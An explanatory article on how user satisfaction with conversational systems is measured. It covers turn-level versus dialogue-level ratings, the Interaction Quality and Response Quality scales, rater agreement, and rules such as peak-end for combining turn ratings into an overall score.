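# Turn-level and dialogue-level user satisfaction in conversational systems

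## What turn ratings and dialogue ratings measure

A conversational system is a computer program that people talk or type to in ordinary language. Examples include an automated telephone line for bus times, a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, and an assistant built on a large language model. Researchers and companies usually record users' satisfaction with these systems as a number, often from 1 to 5. They can ask for a rating after every reply or once for the whole conversation, and the two methods often give conflicting results for the same conversation.

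A user can rate most replies in a conversation highly and still give the whole conversation a low rating. Suppose a traveller tells an assistant that she flies abroad in six weeks and has to renew her passport. The assistant lists the documents she needs, gives her the exact rules for the photograph, and drafts a short letter explaining a change of surname that she can send unedited. She rates each of these three replies 5 out of 5. After posting everything, she asks when the passport will arrive. The assistant answers that the ordinary service takes ten weeks, and that an express service exists but needs a different form. She gives that reply a 2, so her four ratings average 4.25. But she rates the conversation as a whole 1 out of 5, because she is going to miss her flight.

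*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from work on Alexa. A user books a cab, then asks to cancel it, but the system confirms the booking and charges $50. The three replies score 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7, while the conversation scores 1. In a contrasting example, a user fails to get a restaurant table and the system offers no alternative, but the user still rates the conversation 4.

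Those cases are illustrations, but the same researchers also analysed 3,129 sampled Alexa conversations. Ratings of single replies were skewed more towards the top of the scale than ratings of whole conversations (skewness of −0.64 against −0.27). This fits the traveller's case, but experts rated the replies and users rated the conversations, so some of the gap may come from the difference in raters.

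### Four separate choices

A turn $t_n = (t_n^u, t_n^s)$ is one user message $t_n^u$ and the system's reply $t_n^s$. A dialogue is the whole sequence of turns, $t_1$ to $t_N$. Turn-level satisfaction is how satisfied the user is with one turn, or how satisfied they are at that point in the dialogue. Dialogue-level satisfaction is the user's single judgement of the whole dialogue, normally given after it ends.

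Search researchers use "session" for dialogue, and older speech research uses "exchange" for turn. These terms can also differ in where the unit begins and ends. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) defines an exchange as the system's prompt followed by the caller's answer, so a caller's irritated response belongs to the same exchange as the prompt that preceded it. Under the definition above, that response would begin the next turn.

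The definition of turn-level satisfaction covers both satisfaction with the system's response at a turn and satisfaction with the interaction so far. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) collected both kinds of rating from the same people. Eight users pursued 30 goals with Alexa. At each turn, they rated the system's response for 15 of the goals and the interaction so far for the other 15. Both procedures produce a rating from 1 to 5 for every turn, so the two sets of ratings look the same even though they measure different things.

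A rating of a single turn can mean something very different from a rating of the dialogue so far. The last reply the traveller received was prompt and accurate, and on its own it probably deserves a 4 or a 5, but her 2 rates the whole dialogue up to that point. In the bus-information calls that Ultes and colleagues analysed, every dialogue starts at 5, on the reasoning that nothing has gone wrong yet, and the ratings move from there. A 3 at the eighth exchange might therefore mean that the eighth exchange was poor, or that it was fine and the fourth was terrible. Of two scales used by outside raters, Interaction Quality covers the dialogue so far and Response Quality covers the single turn. The dialogue so far may also be harder to rate. In the Alexa study, the researchers discarded turns where users were unsure of their own so-far rating.

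People can rate a turn during the conversation or after it, and the timing can change the rating. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) collected 1,131 conversations between 51 users and human agents who imitated an AI search system. Users rated each turn only after the conversation had ended, and then rated the whole dialogue, so they already knew the outcome when they rated the turns. The traveller who gives the first reply a 5 at the time might give it a 1 afterwards, because it ignored her six weeks. Both ratings are valid, since she bases the first on what she could see at the time and the second on how useful the reply proved to be.

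Ratings can also come from third parties, who read or hear the dialogue without having taken part. Chu and colleagues asked three such raters per dialogue to put themselves in the user's place. Even when all three gave the same grade on the five-point scale, it matched the user's own grade for only 71% of turns and 62% of dialogues. Merging the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", raises both figures to about 91%, which means that much of the disagreement was between those two grades. Ultes and colleagues hold that only users can report their own satisfaction, but they still recommend third-party ratings, largely because user ratings are so expensive to collect.

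How much turn ratings burden users depends on whether users are asked for them. In a laboratory, researchers can request a rating at every turn. On a telephone line, as Ultes and colleagues point out, the caller would have to press a key or speak a score after each exchange, which lengthens the call and may put people off calling again. Bodigutla and colleagues, in the 2019 study, add that asking for ratings can itself cause dissatisfaction. An operator can instead rely on ratings that users volunteer, such as thumbs ratings, which are optional one-click marks on single replies. The operator then has no ratings from users who don't click, whether or not they are satisfied.

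The four choices combine freely, and "turn-level rating" settles only part of one of them:

| Rating | What people judge | When | Who judges | Requested or volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers in the data of Ultes and colleagues | The dialogue so far | During | User | Requested |
| Users' turn ratings in Chu and colleagues | One turn | After | User | Requested |
| Outside raters' turn ratings in Chu and colleagues | One turn | After | Third party | Requested |
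| Alexa users' final ratings in Bodigutla and colleagues (2020) | The whole dialogue | After | User | Requested |
| Thumbs rating | One reply | Usually during | User | Volunteered |

### Experienced and remembered utility

Psychologists who study pleasure and pain make a similar distinction. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, from remembered utility, which is the person's evaluation of a whole episode afterwards. They call both "experienced utility", as opposed to the utility that economists infer from people's choices. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, define experienced utility by moments alone, and the term has that sense here.

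People's ratings during an experience can differ greatly from their overall rating afterward. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied greatly in length, yet the correlation between length and overall rating was only .03. The worst moment and the last moments together predicted the overall rating, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end and says that the noise ruined the whole experience. They argue that the noise ruined only the memory, because the listener had already had half an hour of pleasure.

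It is tempting to map this straight onto ratings. A turn rating given during the dialogue would be a sample of experienced utility, and the dialogue rating would be remembered utility. Even the average of the turn ratings has a rough counterpart. Kahneman and colleagues define total utility as a standard for how an episode ought to be valued, and prove that under three axioms it ranks episodes by

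$$U = \int v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$ and $v$ is a non-decreasing function with $v(0)=0$. The order of the good and bad moments makes no difference to $U$. When remembered utility departs from this standard, they treat the departure as an error.

It would be wrong to apply this to the traveller and treat 4.25 as her true satisfaction and the 1 as an error of memory. One of the axioms treats the value of each stretch of time as independent of the others, which works only if every momentary rating already reflects whatever matters from earlier moments. A report of pain plausibly does, but the traveller's first 5 missed a defect that was already in the reply and that she had no way to know about. Whether a task has succeeded often becomes clear only at the end. Adding up ratings of the dialogue so far doesn't work either, because each rating already includes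 the earlier turns and the sum counts an early failure repeatedly.

Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, makes this objection to Kahneman's programme in general, arguing that people later learn things that bear on how well they were doing before. One example, borrowed from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, is a woman who lives contentedly with a partner until she discovers that the partner has been using her. Intuitions differ on whether she had been happy, but Alexandrova claims that the woman must at least be free to revise her estimate. The passport case leaves less room for disagreement, because the traveller wanted a passport in time and the pleasantness of the replies was irrelevant to that.

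Kahneman and Riis accept, contrary to Kahneman's earlier position, that retrospective evaluations are more than flawed readings of momentary happiness, partly because such evaluations drive decisions. They cite a study of holidays in which the enjoyment people recalled, rather than the enjoyment they had reported at the time, predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip. By the same logic, the traveller's 1 probably predicts better than her 4.25 whether she will use the assistant again.

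Memory shortcuts can still distort dialogue ratings. The music lover and the traveller could both give a rating of 1, one because of a noisy last minute and the other because of a real failure, and nobody could tell from the rating alone which reason applied.

Turn ratings also differ from instant utility, which is how good or bad the experience is now, because the rater judges a reply against what the user wanted. A user may enjoy a charming but useless reply and still mark it down. On the scale that Bodigutla and colleagues gave their outside raters in 2019, a 5 means that the system understood the request and satisfied it completely and efficiently, and a 4 allows for surplus information or extra turns. The scale doesn't mention feelings. Standards also differ between people. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an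 automatic evaluator for assistants' replies whose functions include identifying, for each user, what raises a reply from a 3 to a 4 and from a 4 to a 5.

The episodes in Kahneman's experiments also differed from dialogues. They were short, the subjects were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that the exact pattern may be specific to such situations. Someone talking to an assistant can rephrase, complain, change the subject or leave, so the peak-end rule needs to be tested separately on dialogues.

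### What each rating is good for

Anyone who has to repair a system needs turn ratings. A rating of the whole conversation, as Wang and colleagues note, cannot identify the reply that caused the trouble, and a few key turns may dominate the final experience. In the 2019 study, Bodigutla and colleagues found single-turn ratings better than so-far ratings for identifying defective turns, because a so-far rating depends on the ratings before it. The timing of the rating also matters. The traveller's ratings during the dialogue point to the fourth turn, where she got the bad news, but the fault was in the first turn and can be found only by rating with hindsight.

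A system that adapts during a dialogue, for example by asking a clarifying question or passing a caller to a human, needs an estimate of satisfaction before the dialogue ends. Ultes and colleagues reject measures that cover only the whole dialogue for this reason. Bodigutla and colleagues designed their 2020 turn-level model to use only the current and earlier steps so that it could run live. Some of its inputs compare a request with the user's next one, so the full estimate for a turn is available only after the user's next message.

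Dialogue ratings measure how well the whole conversation went. The main alternative is task success, which records whether the user got what they came for. Both Alexa papers object that task success misses frustration along the way and assumes that someone knows the user's goal in advance. For example, a dialogue counts as a success even if the user needed six attempts to get the right cab. The 2020 paper also argues that a system trained to maximise satisfaction with the whole dialogue needs a measure at that level, since ratings of individual turns don't determine whether the dialogue was satisfactory. However, dialogue ratings yield little data. The 3,129 dialogues in that study contained 20,167 turns, so each overall rating covered more than six turns on average, without identifying which of them had influenced it.

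## Collecting ratings of turns and of whole dialogues

Users can rate each turn during the dialogue or afterwards, or third parties can rate a recording.

### During the dialogue, afterwards, or from a recording

Users who rate during the dialogue don't yet know how it will end, so the outcome can't influence their ratings, but rating interrupts the dialogue. Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models*, treated the user's opinion as a process that evolves throughout the dialogue, which requires a rating at every step. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, describe that study's set-up. Participants spoke to a restaurant information system operated by a hidden person, and the dialogue halted after each step until they had picked a label from "bad" to "excellent". They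 also followed scripts, so all dialogues in a scenario had the same length. The scripts make the dialogues easy to compare, but leave little room for users to rephrase, complain or hang up, as dissatisfied users normally do.

Asking users to rate each turn may also change their opinion of the conversation. The pauses slow it down, and users who have to grade every reply may notice faults they would otherwise have overlooked. The size of this effect is unclear. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, gave the same warning about dissatisfaction as the later Alexa study, but neither paper measured the effect. Researchers could measure it by dropping the turn questions for a random half of the users and comparing the two groups' final ratings.

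Schmitt and colleagues consider it nearly impossible in practice to track the satisfaction of real users doing real tasks. The alternatives are to ask laboratory users with invented tasks or to have other people judge real calls. Laboratory ratings may understate how much a failure matters, because someone who is only pretending to need a bus loses nothing when the system fails to find one.

Having users go back over a finished dialogue to rate it, as Chu and colleagues did, avoids interrupting the conversation. It takes longer, though, because users have to go through everything twice. Hindsight also affects the ratings, so they don't show when the user became unhappy.

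Recordings usually take the least work to rate, because nobody has to build a rating device into the system and the raters can work whenever they like. Rating them can still be a lot of work. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues describe a collection of 401 calls with 9,638 exchanges in *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus*. Three people scored each exchange, producing almost 29,000 scores.

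Third-party raters have to guess what the user felt. Chu and colleagues examined 33 dialogues in which the user's rating and the third party's differed by at least two points. They attribute part of the gap to matters of taste, such as whether a reply is too long or too short.

A rater's estimate of the user's satisfaction depends on whether the rater has seen the user's next message. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) used 40 annotators, who rated satisfaction from only the conversation before that message. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, object that users' preferences shift from turn to turn and that raters then fall back on their own opinions. They told their raters to rely on the user's next message instead.

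Both methods have drawbacks. A rater who sees the user's next message learns more about the user's opinion only if the user expresses one, so users who don't complain about a bad reply look satisfied. Showing raters the next message can also produce odd results. Under the instructions of Siro and colleagues, a film recommendation counts as relevant if the user answers that she has already seen the film and liked it, even though she still needs a film to watch. A rater who doesn't see the next message judges how good the reply looked at the time, with only the information a live system has when it decides what to do next.

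### Interaction Quality: the dialogue so far

Third-party raters can agree very little when they lack detailed instructions. Schmitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which two raters' scores for qualities such as the smoothness of a conversation correlated at only 0.04 to 0.32. In response, they wrote 16 rules for a new scale, Interaction Quality (IQ), and applied it to calls to Let's Go, a telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. They avoided the name "user satisfaction" because a caller's satisfaction also depends on her attitude to machines, her opinion of the synthetic voice and the noise around her. They wanted raters to ignore these factors and judge how the dialogue was going.

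Ulm University's *Updated Parameterized & Annotated CMU Let’s Go Database (LEGOv2)* reprints the rules with small changes. The main ones are:

- Every dialogue starts at 5, and the score stays at 5 for the first user input.
- From one exchange to the next, the score normally rises or falls by one point at most.
- It can fall by two points for hot anger or sudden frustration, and go straight to 1 if the dialogue collapses, for example when a caller reasonably hangs up.
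- It can rise by two points if the user realises that she has to approach the system differently and then succeeds.
- After a long bad stretch, the rater should raise the score more slowly.
- If a call contains several independent queries, the rater judges each one separately. The first exchange of a new query takes over the last score of the old one, but after that the earlier history no longer counts.

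One of the real calls shows why the history matters. A caller wanted the 28X bus to the airport at seven in the morning on 23 November. The system proposed the wrong bus, two wrong departure times and a wrong destination. Much later it asked when the caller would like to travel and correctly recognized "seven a.m.", but by then it had recorded the airport as both the start and the end of the trip. The caller hung up. A person who heard only the exchange about the travel time might score it highly, but an IQ rater has to take the preceding twenty-odd exchanges into account.

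The rules improved agreement without making it complete. On the first 200 calls, the three raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 on average. Spearman's coefficient $\rho$ measures whether two sets of scores put the exchanges in the same order, so it can be perfect even if one rater is always a point lower. Cohen's kappa measures how often raters give the same score, corrected for chance:

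$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_c$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.31. A weighted version treats a disagreement between scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ on a five-point scale as $|r_1 - r_2|/4$ of a full disagreement, so a 4 against a 5 costs little. With these weights, the kappa for the same calls is 0.54. Studies often report just one of the two versions, and anyone comparing them should check which.

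In 21% of exchanges, all three raters chose different scores, so a majority vote could not determine the final score. Schmitt and colleagues used the median, which matched an individual rater's score 70% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the rounded mean.

### Response Quality: each turn alone

Response Quality (RQ), which the Alexa researchers introduced in 2019, does not use a running score. Raters hear the whole conversation, including the user's reaction to the reply, but judge only how well the system handled the request at that turn. According to Bodigutla and colleagues, a 1 means that the system failed to understand and fulfil the request, and a 2 means that it understood the request but did not satisfy it in any way. A 3 means that it partly satisfied the request or explained how the user could get what she wanted. The top two grades, described earlier, are for satisfied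 requests.

Examples help raters apply such grades. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (2020) gives some for a similar scale. A user asks whether bacon is bad for her health, and the system apologises and says it isn't sure, which scores 1. Another asks about humidity, and the system apologises for having no daily forecast, which scores 2. Neither user gets an answer, but the system at least identified the second question as being about the weather.

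The two schemes give different scores after even a single failure. Suppose a caller is planning one bus trip to the airport:

| Turn | What happens | RQ | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks which bus goes to the airport, and the system names the right one | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | She asks when the first one leaves on Monday, and the system reads out the fares | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | She repeats the question angrily, and the system gives the right time | 4 | 3 |
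| 4 | She asks where the stop is, and the system tells her | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | She asks how long the ride takes, and the system tells her | 5 | 5 |

At turn 2 the RQ rater gives a 1 because the system misunderstood the question. The IQ rater would normally take off one point but may take off two because the caller is suddenly frustrated. At turn 3 the system answers correctly. The RQ rater gives a 4 because the answer took an extra turn, so even RQ ratings depend slightly on earlier turns. The IQ rater decides that the caller is still annoyed, leaves the score at 3, and then raises it one point at a time. Another rater might have given a 4 at turn 3 and a 5 at turn 4, since the rules only limit how fast a score may rise.

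Both columns average 4.0, but they are useful for different things. A developer who searches for low RQ scores finds turn 2 immediately. Low IQ scores point equally to turns 2 and 3, although the system did nothing wrong at turn 3. With IQ, the developer has to look for the turn where the score falls, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of the size of the fault. If the caller had stayed calm, the same mistake would have taken the IQ score from 5 to 4. IQ is more useful for deciding whether to transfer the caller to a human, because she is still annoyed at turn 3 and the RQ scores mostly don't reflect that.

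### How closely third parties match users

Ultes, Schmitt and Minker tested in 2013 whether IQ ratings can replace users' own ratings. In a laboratory, 38 users made 128 calls to the Let's Go system and rated their satisfaction at each of 2,897 exchanges. Advanced students of computer science and engineering served as the expert raters and later scored the same calls from recordings. The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.5, and their distributions differed significantly.

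Ultes and colleagues hoped to estimate user satisfaction accurately from cheap expert ratings. They trained statistical models on the expert ratings and tested how well the models predicted users' ratings. They calculated the share of correct predictions for each of the five scores and averaged these shares; guessing would give 0.20. Models trained on users' ratings reached up to 0.50, while those trained on expert ratings reached at most 0.35. A more elaborate method that estimated how user and expert scores correspond did no better. The researchers concede that neither result is acceptable.

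They still recommend expert ratings. Their reasons are that expert ratings cost less and are similar enough to users' ratings, that models predict expert ratings more accurately, and that most applications, such as a system that adapts during the call, don't need the users' own ratings.

The advice is sound for that last purpose but too broad otherwise. A correlation of 0.66 means that the experts' ranking of exchanges accounts for about 44% of the variation in the users' ranking. Even that figure probably overstates the agreement, because both sets of ratings start every call at 5 and therefore match at the beginning. The greater predictability of expert ratings is also weak evidence in their favour, since people who follow written rules will be easier to predict whether or not the rules reflect what users feel. Expert ratings are good enough to detect that a call is going badly, but a company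 that wants to state how satisfied its users are has to ask some of them.

RQ ratings came closer to users' opinions. In the study of eight Alexa users with 30 goals, the average score of three RQ raters correlated at 0.76 with the users' own ratings of the system's responses, over 950 turns. The raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, at 0.94, and three novice raters who scored turns from another 400 conversations still reached 0.75.

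IQ did much worse in the same study. Over 700 turns, agreement among raters averaged 0.20, and their scores correlated at 0.32 with the users' ratings of the interaction so far. In the earlier paper, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues report 0.26 and 0.36. Both agreement figures are far below the 0.72 among raters of the bus calls.

The probable cause is the rule about independent queries. An Alexa user can move from music to the calendar to the weather within a minute, and to follow the rule, raters have to recognise where each new query begins and disregard what came before. When Bodigutla and colleagues asked raters to mark these points, the raters' kappa was only 0.16.

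An invented dialogue in the same paper shows the difficulty. A user asks Alexa to cancel her evening appointment, and the system doesn't understand. She then asks it to cancel her seven o'clock event if it is raining, and it succeeds. A rater who sees the second request as another attempt at the first should still count the failure against the dialogue, while one who sees it as a new query about the weather and the calendar should ignore the failure. Both readings are reasonable, and they lead to different scores for every turn that follows.

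Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore (2017), in *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, provide evidence that IQ can work outside bus information. They applied the IQ rules to calls to two commercial customer-service systems, one for devices and one for hospitality. Two people both rated 20 dialogues from each system, and their ratings correlated at 0.72 and 0.66, about the same as for the bus calls. These dialogues were only 5 to 10 turns long, and the system established the reason for the call at the start. So IQ can still work when the subject changes between dialogues, and the trouble seems to come from changes of subject within a dialogue.

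The comparison between RQ and IQ is still not quite fair to IQ, since users too may find the interaction so far harder to rate. All the study's comparisons with users use ratings from just eight people, so the 0.76 could easily be different for a larger and more varied group.

### Ratings of the whole dialogue

Dialogue ratings are simpler to collect than turn ratings because one question at the end is enough, so the conversation isn't interrupted. For their second data set, Bodigutla and colleagues asked ten people to pursue 40 goals with Alexa and rate each dialogue from 1 to 5 when it ended, whether or not they had succeeded. This produced 1,042 ratings.

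Researchers can also use a questionnaire. Ultes and colleagues name two for speech systems, SASSI (2000) and the International Telecommunication Union's Recommendation P.851 (2003). PARADISE, an early method for predicting user satisfaction, also relied on questionnaires. Asking several questions can show why a user is dissatisfied, and misreading one of them affects the result less. But a caller who only wanted a bus time is unlikely to answer a page of questions. The Net Promoter Score, as Stoyanchev and colleagues explain, is based on a single question about whether the customer would recommend the service. The answer may depend more on the customer's opinion of the company than on the dialogue they just had.

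Whatever the form, much of the variation in dialogue ratings comes from the people who give them. A rating can be split into parts:

$$r_{ud} = s_{ud} + b_u + e_{ud},$$

where $s_{ud}$ is how satisfied user $u$ was with dialogue $d$, $b_u$ is how generous that user is with ratings in general, and $e_{ud}$ is chance. If generous users happen to test system A and strict users test system B, A looks better even if the two are identical. In the Alexa data, each person gave about a hundred ratings on average, so a single generous user could affect a tenth of the data.

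Subtracting each user's average rating removes $b_u$, but it also removes real differences in how well the system served people, so someone whose dialogues all went badly would come out as average. It is safer to have every user try both systems, in random order, and to compare the ratings within each user. Users can also make a choice instead of giving a score. In one method in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), a crowdworker chats and, after each message, picks the better of two replies from different systems. A generous person and a strict one can make the same choice, but it shows only which system is better, not whether either is good.

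Rating scales can also be ambiguous, especially in the middle. On the Alexa dialogue scale, a 3 meant "moderately satisfied (or slightly dissatisfied)", and the researchers counted it as satisfied. Siro and colleagues counted a 3 as satisfactory in their first study and as unsatisfactory in their second. If many users choose the middle grade, this decision can considerably change the share of users counted as satisfied.

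The labels for the scores also vary. An IQ score of 4 meant "good" in the 2011 rules but means "slightly unsatisfied" in the later release of the data. The average IQ score rose from 3.39 for calls from 2006 to 4.46 for calls from 2007, and Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues suggest that an updated bus system may explain the rise. That may well be right, but if the raters of the later calls used the new labels, some of the rise could come from the wording, because a rater who found an exchange good but imperfect would no longer want to give it a 4.

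Ratings also vary with the user's experience of the system. Half of the ten Alexa users were experienced, and the other half had barely spoken to such a system and had never used the functions in the test. Bodigutla and colleagues recruited both groups because earlier models of dialogue ratings had not generalized from one population to another. An experienced user knows which phrasings work and what the system cannot do, so she may run into fewer failures and be less surprised by the same failure. A company that tests only on its own staff will miss these differences between experienced and new users.

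### What the ratings reflect

An overall score doesn't explain itself, so Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke asked raters about six specific qualities as well. They used conversations from a collection in which one person looks for a film and another, who plays the system, recommends some. The raters were crowdworkers who had not taken part. They judged two qualities for each of three selected replies:

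- relevance: whether the recommendation suits the user
- interestingness: whether the system chats naturally while recommending

They judged the other four for the whole dialogue:

- understanding: whether the system grasps what the user wants
- task completion: whether the user finally accepts a suggestion
- efficiency: whether a suitable suggestion comes within the first three exchanges
- interest arousal: whether the system makes the user curious about a film she doesn't know

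Raters should score each quality at the level, turn or dialogue, where they can observe it. Interest arousal, for example, takes at least two turns to observe, because the user has to react to an unfamiliar title before the system can interest her in it.

The first study, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, covered 40 dialogues. The second extended it to 200 dialogues and 600 replies and added a satisfaction rating for each reply. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the rating of the whole dialogue:

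| Rating | Level | 40 dialogues | 200 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Turn | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Interestingness | Turn | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Satisfaction with the reply | Turn | – | 0.54 |
| Understanding | Dialogue | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Task completion | Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Interest arousal | Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Efficiency | Dialogue | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Satisfaction with a single reply depended mostly on relevance. In the larger study, relevance alone explained 38% of the variance in the reply ratings, and interestingness alone explained 9%. Together they still explained 38%, so interestingness added almost nothing. For satisfaction with the whole dialogue, task completion explained the most variance on its own (41%), followed by interest arousal (37%) and understanding (35%). The four dialogue qualities together explained 56%, compared with 31% for the three turn ratings together.

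In the larger study, raters still found 62% of the inefficient dialogues satisfactory overall. Their comments suggest that they forgave extra turns as long as the user got a good suggestion in the end. Dialogues with irrelevant replies could also be satisfactory. In the first study, 43% of such replies came from dialogues that raters found satisfactory.

The ranking of the qualities is more trustworthy than the size of the correlations. All the correlations fell when the sample grew from 40 to 200 dialogues, some by a third or more. The design also inflates them, because the same person rated the qualities and then the dialogue as a whole. In the second study, the instructions told raters to base the overall rating on the ratings they had just given, so some of the correlation only reflects raters following instructions. The raters also inferred satisfaction from what the user wrote. Siro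 and colleagues acknowledge this in the first study and plan to collect such ratings from users directly.

Raters scored the replies first and then the whole dialogue on a new page, with no way to go back, so that they could not adjust their reply scores to fit the overall one. The reply scores could still influence the overall rating, because someone who has just graded three replies may average those grades.

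### Choosing a design

1. Start with the decision that the ratings have to support. To find and repair bad replies, rate each turn alone, as in RQ. To let a system react during a dialogue, rate the dialogue so far, as in IQ. To compare two systems as a whole, collect dialogue ratings, because *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* finds that they better capture qualities that go beyond the individual replies.
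2. Decide whether the result will be a claim about users. If so, collect ratings from at least a sample of them. Third parties can rate the rest, provided that they also rate the users' sample, so that readers can see how closely the two match.
3. Check whether users pursue several goals in one dialogue. If they do, avoid IQ unless raters can agree on where each goal begins.
4. Decide whether raters may see the user's next message, and report the decision. Hide the message if the ratings should reflect only what a live system could know at that point.
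5. Have three people rate a few dozen dialogues before paying for thousands. Calculate both a correlation and a kappa, and rewrite the instructions if either is low.
6. Ask the overall question on a separate page, and have some raters answer it without rating any turns first. If their answers differ from the others', the turn questions are influencing the overall rating.
7. Record who gave each rating and how experienced they are with the system. When comparing systems, have each person rate both.

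## How turn ratings combine into an overall rating

Someone with a rating for every turn may still need one score for the whole dialogue, for example to compare two versions of an assistant. An aggregation rule is a formula that computes this score from the turn ratings. If the score is meant to represent the user's satisfaction, the test of a rule is how well it predicts users' own ratings of the whole dialogue.

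### Aggregation rules

Let $r_n$ be the rating of turn $n$ in a dialogue of $N$ turns, and $R$ the resulting score. Many rules are weighted means:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n r_n}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n}.$$

When the weights $w_n$ are equal, the weighted mean of the turn ratings is the ordinary mean. If every weight except the last is zero, the score is the last rating, $R = r_N$. In a position-weighted mean, the weights rise or fall steadily over the dialogue. Falling weights fit a primacy effect, in which early turns count more in the overall judgement, and rising weights fit a recency effect, in which late turns count more.

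Other rules depend on the ratings themselves. The minimum, $R = \min_n r_n$, treats a dialogue as only as good as its worst turn. The peak-end rule averages the most extreme rating and the last one:

$$R = \frac{r_k + r_N}{2},$$

where $k$ is the turn whose rating is farthest from the middle of the scale. One can also count the share of turns that satisfied the user, for example those with a 4 or a 5. The automatic evaluator of Wang and colleagues also draws its first line between 3 and 4, before it settles the exact score.

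Two invented dialogues show how much the choice of rule matters. Dialogue A has the ratings 5, 5, 4, 4, 2, and dialogue B has 2, 2, 3, 4, 5.

| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.2 | A |
| Weights falling from 5 to 1 | 4.47 | 2.67 | A |
| Share of turns rated 4 or 5 | 80% | 40% | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Weights rising from 1 to 5 | 3.53 | 3.73 | B |
| Peak-end | 3.5 | 5 | B |
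| Last turn | 2 | 5 | B |

Both dialogues have a best rating of 5 and a worst rating of 2, so the minimum can't distinguish them, and their peak-end scores differ only because of their endings. Some researchers might take the worst turn as the peak, which would make the peak-end scores 2 for A and 3.5 for B, still 1.5 apart.

A moderate recency effect is enough to put B ahead. If each turn counts $\beta$ times as much as the one before it, the two scores are equal when $\beta$ is about 1.30, which gives the last turn a little under a third of the total weight. B scores higher when $\beta$ is above 1.30.

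The right way to combine turn ratings depends on whether the turns serve a single goal. Both users might be trying to get a printer to work. In dialogue A, the assistant explains the error code, the cleaning procedure and the driver very well, but the printer still doesn't print and the assistant suggests buying a new one. In dialogue B, the assistant starts with two useless suggestions but ends up getting the printer to work. Most people would prefer B. If the five turns are instead unrelated questions, on topics such as a recipe, a football score and the weather, the user in A got four good answers out of five, and it hardly matters that the bad one came last. Each dialogue has the same ratings in both cases, so no formula that uses only the ratings can be right for both.

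All of these rules assume that each rating covers a single turn. If raters instead judge the dialogue so far at each turn, their last rating is already an overall rating.

Giving each conversation to the system that wins the most turns can exaggerate differences between systems, which is sometimes useful. In the experiments in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* where crowdworkers chose between two systems' replies, a system that won four of six turns had a win rate of 67% for that conversation. Under this winner-takes-all rule, it gets 100%. The rule raised the win rate of a model with extra dialogue training over one without it from 82% to 93% on the preference question, with the first turn left out. For two nearly equal models, it changed the win rate from 52% to 49%, so it sharpened a clear difference but not a small one. The rule also ignores how bad a turn was, so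 a system could win five turns narrowly, fail disastrously in the sixth and still win the conversation.

### The peak-end rule

Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman proposed the peak-end rule in 1993. In an experiment published the same year, they and two colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the volunteers held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C. They were more willing to repeat the longer trial, even though it added 30 seconds of discomfort. The worst moment was equally bad in both trials, but the longer one ended more mildly.

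The colonoscopy study described earlier was observational. In a later trial, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned patients to a normal procedure or a longer one, in which doctors left the instrument still for three extra minutes at the end. Those minutes were uncomfortable but not painful. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. Because the assignment was random, the milder ending must have caused the difference.

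An experiment by Carmon and Kahneman is closer to a dialogue with a computer. Participants in a simulated queue reported their satisfaction as they waited. Some were dissatisfied for most of the wait but pleased in the last few seconds, because the queue moved faster than they had expected. Afterwards they described the whole experience as satisfying.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from studies of this kind. The peak and the end together correlated at 0.581 with people's overall evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), accounting for about a third of the variation. The first moment, the least intense moment and the trend were weaker predictors, and duration had practically no effect.

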